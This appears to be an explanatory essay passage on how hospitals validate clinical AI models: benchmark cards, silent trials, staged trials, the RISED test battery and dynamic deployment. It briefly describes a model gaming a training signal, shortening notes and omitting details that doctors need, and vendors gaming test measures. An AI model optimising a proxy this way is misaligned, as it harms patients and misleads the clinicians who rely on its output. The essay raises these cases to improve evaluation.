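To judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing, a hospital needs to know how the test differs from the way people will use the model. Raman and colleagues propose a *BenchmarkCard* to record these differences. The benchmark's designers use one half to state who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the necessary information, whether the model answers once or holds a conversation, who makes the final decision, and what counts as success. The hospital uses the other half to state whether each condition will hold on its wards.

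Their example is the study in which members of the public used chatbots. Most entries in the hospital's half would be "No", because patients described their own symptoms over several messages and made the final decision.

After the comparison, Raman and colleagues recommend testing the assumptions in stages. The hospital collects a sample of real conversations and measures how much the model's performance falls on them. It improves the model or the test until the remaining fall is acceptable. It then ranks the assumptions about human decisions and outcomes, sets aside those that existing research supports, and runs behavioural studies or randomised trials to test the most important of the rest. Sometimes the hospital can change the setting instead. If patients often fail to follow good advice, for example, a reminder system might bring their decisions closer to the model's.

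Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that this is too expensive by arguing that checking assumptions about the task takes only a few samples from the place of use, and that early tests can show when a simpler evaluation is enough. This holds for large failures. About 80 conversations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 83% to 64%, the drop they found between single questions and conversations. Detecting a fall from 83% to 78% would take almost 1,000 of each. A small sample that shows no difference is therefore weak evidence that the assumption holds.

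A BenchmarkCard is also easy to fill in generously, because the form allows answers such as "Partially" and the hospital decides how large a fall is acceptable. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the cards improve decisions. They suggest a public database of trials and tested assumptions, which would save each hospital from repeating the work and make implausible answers easier to challenge.

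### Silent trials

A silent trial tests a model on the data that reach it on a ward, rather than on tidy past records, and hides its output from staff. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicted whether infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, had an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had changed. After the team corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent silent datasets.

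The second dataset matters because a team that repairs a model after seeing silent-trial results has used those results to develop it. Unless the next test uses new patients, the silent trial can overstate performance like any other reused test set.

Silent trials can also expose mistakes in how developers chose their original patients. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, gives the example of excluding patients based on facts known only after the model makes its prediction. A developer might leave out everyone who went home within a day, but when a model runs at admission, no one knows yet who those patients will be.

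A silent trial poses little direct risk to patients, but it takes time. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial of a model that predicted how long heart patients would stay at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The trial covered 1,052 admissions, which may be enough for a common outcome. But if only 5% of patients had the condition of interest, the trial would include about 53 cases, and an observed sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the United States, a hospital also has to decide formally whether the software is a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, although the ethics review is usually expedited.

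There is no standard way to run or report silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes a 2026 scoping review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers used the term in different ways, reported different things, and had no formal guidance. A vendor that has only checked that data reach the model can therefore say that its product has passed a silent trial. Choosing a favourable ward or period could also improve the result.

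Even a well-run silent trial can't show what staff would do with the output. Suppose model B from the opening example runs silently and again flags 45 of 50 patients with an infection, along with 76 who have none. According to the records, doctors had already started treating 20 of the 45 before the alert, so the model could have led to earlier treatment for at most 25. The hospital doesn't know how many of those 25 alerts nurses would have acted on, whether the false alarms would have led them to ignore the rest, or whether doctors would have become less watchful. It also doesn't know whether earlier treatment would have changed the outcome.

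*AI as an intervention* suggests that a silent trial should measure an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters. An early outcome is useful for checking predictions, but the heart-drug trial showed that correlation is not enough to establish a benefit. Because a silent trial hides the model's output, the model can't change the outcomes used to judge it, so its AUROC and calibration are free of the feedback that makes results from live systems hard to interpret.

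### From silence to patients' outcomes

In *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose that a successful silent deployment should not by itself allow a system to go live. Each stage would have acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named people responsible for it, and a procedure for switching the system off. Fixing the criteria first makes it harder to explain away a poor result. The design is meant for any disease and uses osteoporosis care as its example. The paper reports no results from using it.

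*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a similar path for models that help doctors choose heart drugs. After development, it requires tests on patients from other places and later periods, then a silent trial. Small studies with clinicians then check for over-reliance, ignored advice and disruption to their work. A randomised trial against ordinary prescribing takes place only after these steps, followed by monitoring after release.

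A hospital can run the randomised trial without delaying the tool for everyone. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, one of the options Xu and colleagues list, wards start using the tool at different times in a random order until all of them have it. Researchers compare wards that have started with those still waiting, adjusting for changes over time.

If the model raises an alert only above a fixed risk, *DEPLOYR* suggests *regression discontinuity* as a cheaper method. With a threshold of 60%, patients at 59% and 61% are very similar, but only the second group triggers an alert. A sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is therefore evidence of the alert's effect. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, so it may miss a benefit for the sickest. It is also unreliable if staff can alter the data to move a patient across the threshold.

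A trial can still use a proxy as its main endpoint, such as the number of alerts accepted or the time to treatment. A vendor that pays for a trial has a reason to prefer such endpoints, because a trial can detect changes in them sooner and with fewer patients. Registering the endpoint in advance prevents the vendor from changing it later but doesn't ensure that it's a good choice.

### Batteries of tests

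A hospital that can't run a trial may try to reduce the risk with several different tests. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, 2026) proposes a battery of tests for models that classify patients, to be used before a silent trial. The battery covers Reliability, Inclusivity, Sensitivity, Equity and Deployability. "Sensitivity" here means how many decisions change when the alarm threshold moves, not the share of ill patients detected.

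For the three statistical measures that count towards the verdict, a model passes only if the whole 95% interval is on the right side of the limit, and fails only if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The table shows the main measures for three of the study's four patient groups. The fourth had only 61 test patients.

| Dimension and measure | Limit | Synthetic patients | Diabetes records, 1999–2008 | US health survey, 2024 |
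|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: decisions changed by small changes to the input | Below 5% | 6.4%, fail | 0.04%, pass | 1.1%, pass |
| Inclusivity: AUROC gap between best and worst patient groups | 0.05 | 0.059, inconclusive | 0.262, fail | 0.328, fail |
| Sensitivity: most decisions changed by moving the threshold | 10% | 19.9%, fail | 49.1%, fail | 22.5%, fail |
| Deployability: time to process the test patients | 500 ms | 1.4 ms, pass | 6.6 ms, pass | 1.1 ms, pass |

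The equity check compares the model's scores with a measure of patients' need, but Bellibatlu does not let it decide the verdict because the result changed too much with the choice of measure. On the diabetes records, the correlation was 0.15 with one measure and 0.76 with another. The hospital instead has to find a measure of need that is independent of the model. Such a measure might have exposed the fault in the cost algorithm.

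The battery can distinguish between models with similar AUROCs. On the synthetic patients, three types of model had AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.963, but small changes to the input altered 6.4% of decisions for one of them and only 2.7% and 1.9% for the others. The tests need very little computation, but they require a few thousand patients with known outcomes to produce clear results.

Bellibatlu set the limits in advance from published conventions and personal judgement, and acknowledges that no study links the 5% limit for Reliability to patient harm. The interval for the synthetic patients ran from 5.8% to 7.0%, so a limit of 7.5% would turn the failure into a pass under the stated rule, although the paper calls that case inconclusive.

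Reasonable models can also exceed some of the limits. The threshold test moves the alarm threshold from 50% to values between 10% and 90%. A well-calibrated model will fail if more than a tenth of patients have a true risk between 10% and 50%, which probably explains much of the 49.1% for diabetes patients. The Inclusivity measure is the gap between the best and worst groups, so chance tends to widen it. If 13 separate groups had the same true AUROC, each measured with a standard error of 0.02, the expected gap would be about 0.067, which is over the limit. In the survey data, two of the groups had only about 14 and 26 test patients.

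The main measures are easy to game on their own. About 7.5% of people in the survey had a history of heart disease. A model that gave everyone a risk of 7.5% would pass all four measures in the table, because it would never change its decision, would have an AUROC of 0.5 in every group, and would run instantly. Yet it would not help a doctor identify which patients are at higher risk. The actual model, with an AUROC of 0.836, failed two of the measures. A vendor could also pass the threshold test by pushing every score below 10% or above 90%, which would make the probabilities less accurate. The measures therefore need to be used alongside tests of discrimination and calibration.

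The study does not show that models that pass the tests help patients more than models that fail. Bellibatlu used existing datasets and models trained for the study, and none of the models guided anyone's care. The different patterns of failure show that the tests measure different things. To show that the tests predict benefit, researchers would have to follow many models into use and compare their test results with patients' outcomes.

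### Whether validation takes too long

All of these designs take time, and patients may miss the benefits of a useful tool during the delay. If the Taiwanese estimate is right, the alerts prevented about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 similar patients a year that waited two years for another trial would have about 140 deaths that the alerts would have prevented. The vendor might also have replaced the software by then.

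The value of waiting depends on how many tools do harm and how long the evidence remains useful. Suppose seven of ten tools each prevent 70 deaths a year and the other three each cause 70. Releasing them all at once prevents a net 280 deaths a year. Testing them for two years and releasing only the good ones prevents 490 a year from then on. Testing prevents more deaths overall only if the tools stay in use for more than about 4.7 years, or 3.3 years if half of patients get the tools during the trials. If five of the ten tools are harmful, immediate release prevents no deaths on balance, so testing does better as soon as the trials are over.

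Validation is harder when vendors replace their models every year. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, argue that hospitals should stop treating a model as a fixed product. Usually, a developer trains a model, freezes it and then deploys it. They point out that language models can learn from new data and from users, that the interface and the staff also affect results, and that hospitals may soon run many models that interact. Trials have not kept up. Reviews had found only 41 randomised trials of machine learning in medicine by 2022 and 86 by 2024.

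An alternative, *dynamic deployment*, lets the system keep changing while the hospital measures its effects. It is based on adaptive clinical trials, which researchers have used for more than 30 years. In some early drug trials, researchers update a statistical model with each patient's result and use it to assign the next patients, so fewer people receive a treatment that is doing badly. A hospital could similarly assign patients at random to ordinary care, the current model or a new version, and assign more patients to whichever does best. It would not need a separate trial for every update.

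This addresses the delay between trials well, but the comparison with drugs is incomplete. An adaptive drug trial changes who gets the drug, while the drug stays the same. If the model also changes, the trial's overall result is an average over versions. Suppose the first version prevents ten deaths per 1,000 patients and the second causes two. If each treats half the patients, the trial will show four deaths prevented per 1,000, even though the version now in use is harmful. The hospital would need enough patients to judge each major version separately, and it can't use deaths within 90 days to decide on an update after a week.

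Dynamic deployment can also create the problem it is meant to detect, because training on a signal puts optimisation pressure on it. Rosenthal and colleagues list signals the system could learn from, including readmissions, the time doctors spend on each note, user feedback and satisfaction surveys. A model that learned to shorten notes might save time by leaving out details the next doctor needs. A hospital could apply the separation rule by letting the system learn from some signals and reserving others, such as deaths and independently reviewed complications, for deciding whether to keep the system.

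Rosenthal and colleagues see less benefit from the approach for tasks with a predictable structure, such as diagnosis from images, and think the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots or systems that act without human supervision. Hospitals would also have to pay for patient follow-up and for the infrastructure to collect and use feedback. Many leading language models are closed products that a hospital can't retrain.

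They would also allow dynamic deployment without a control group. The hospital could then see whether outcomes were getting better or worse, but not whether the model was responsible. Keeping a small, randomly chosen share of patients on ordinary care would provide a control group as versions change. If the model works, those patients will miss some of its benefit, so the hospital would have to decide how large a group it can justify and for how long.
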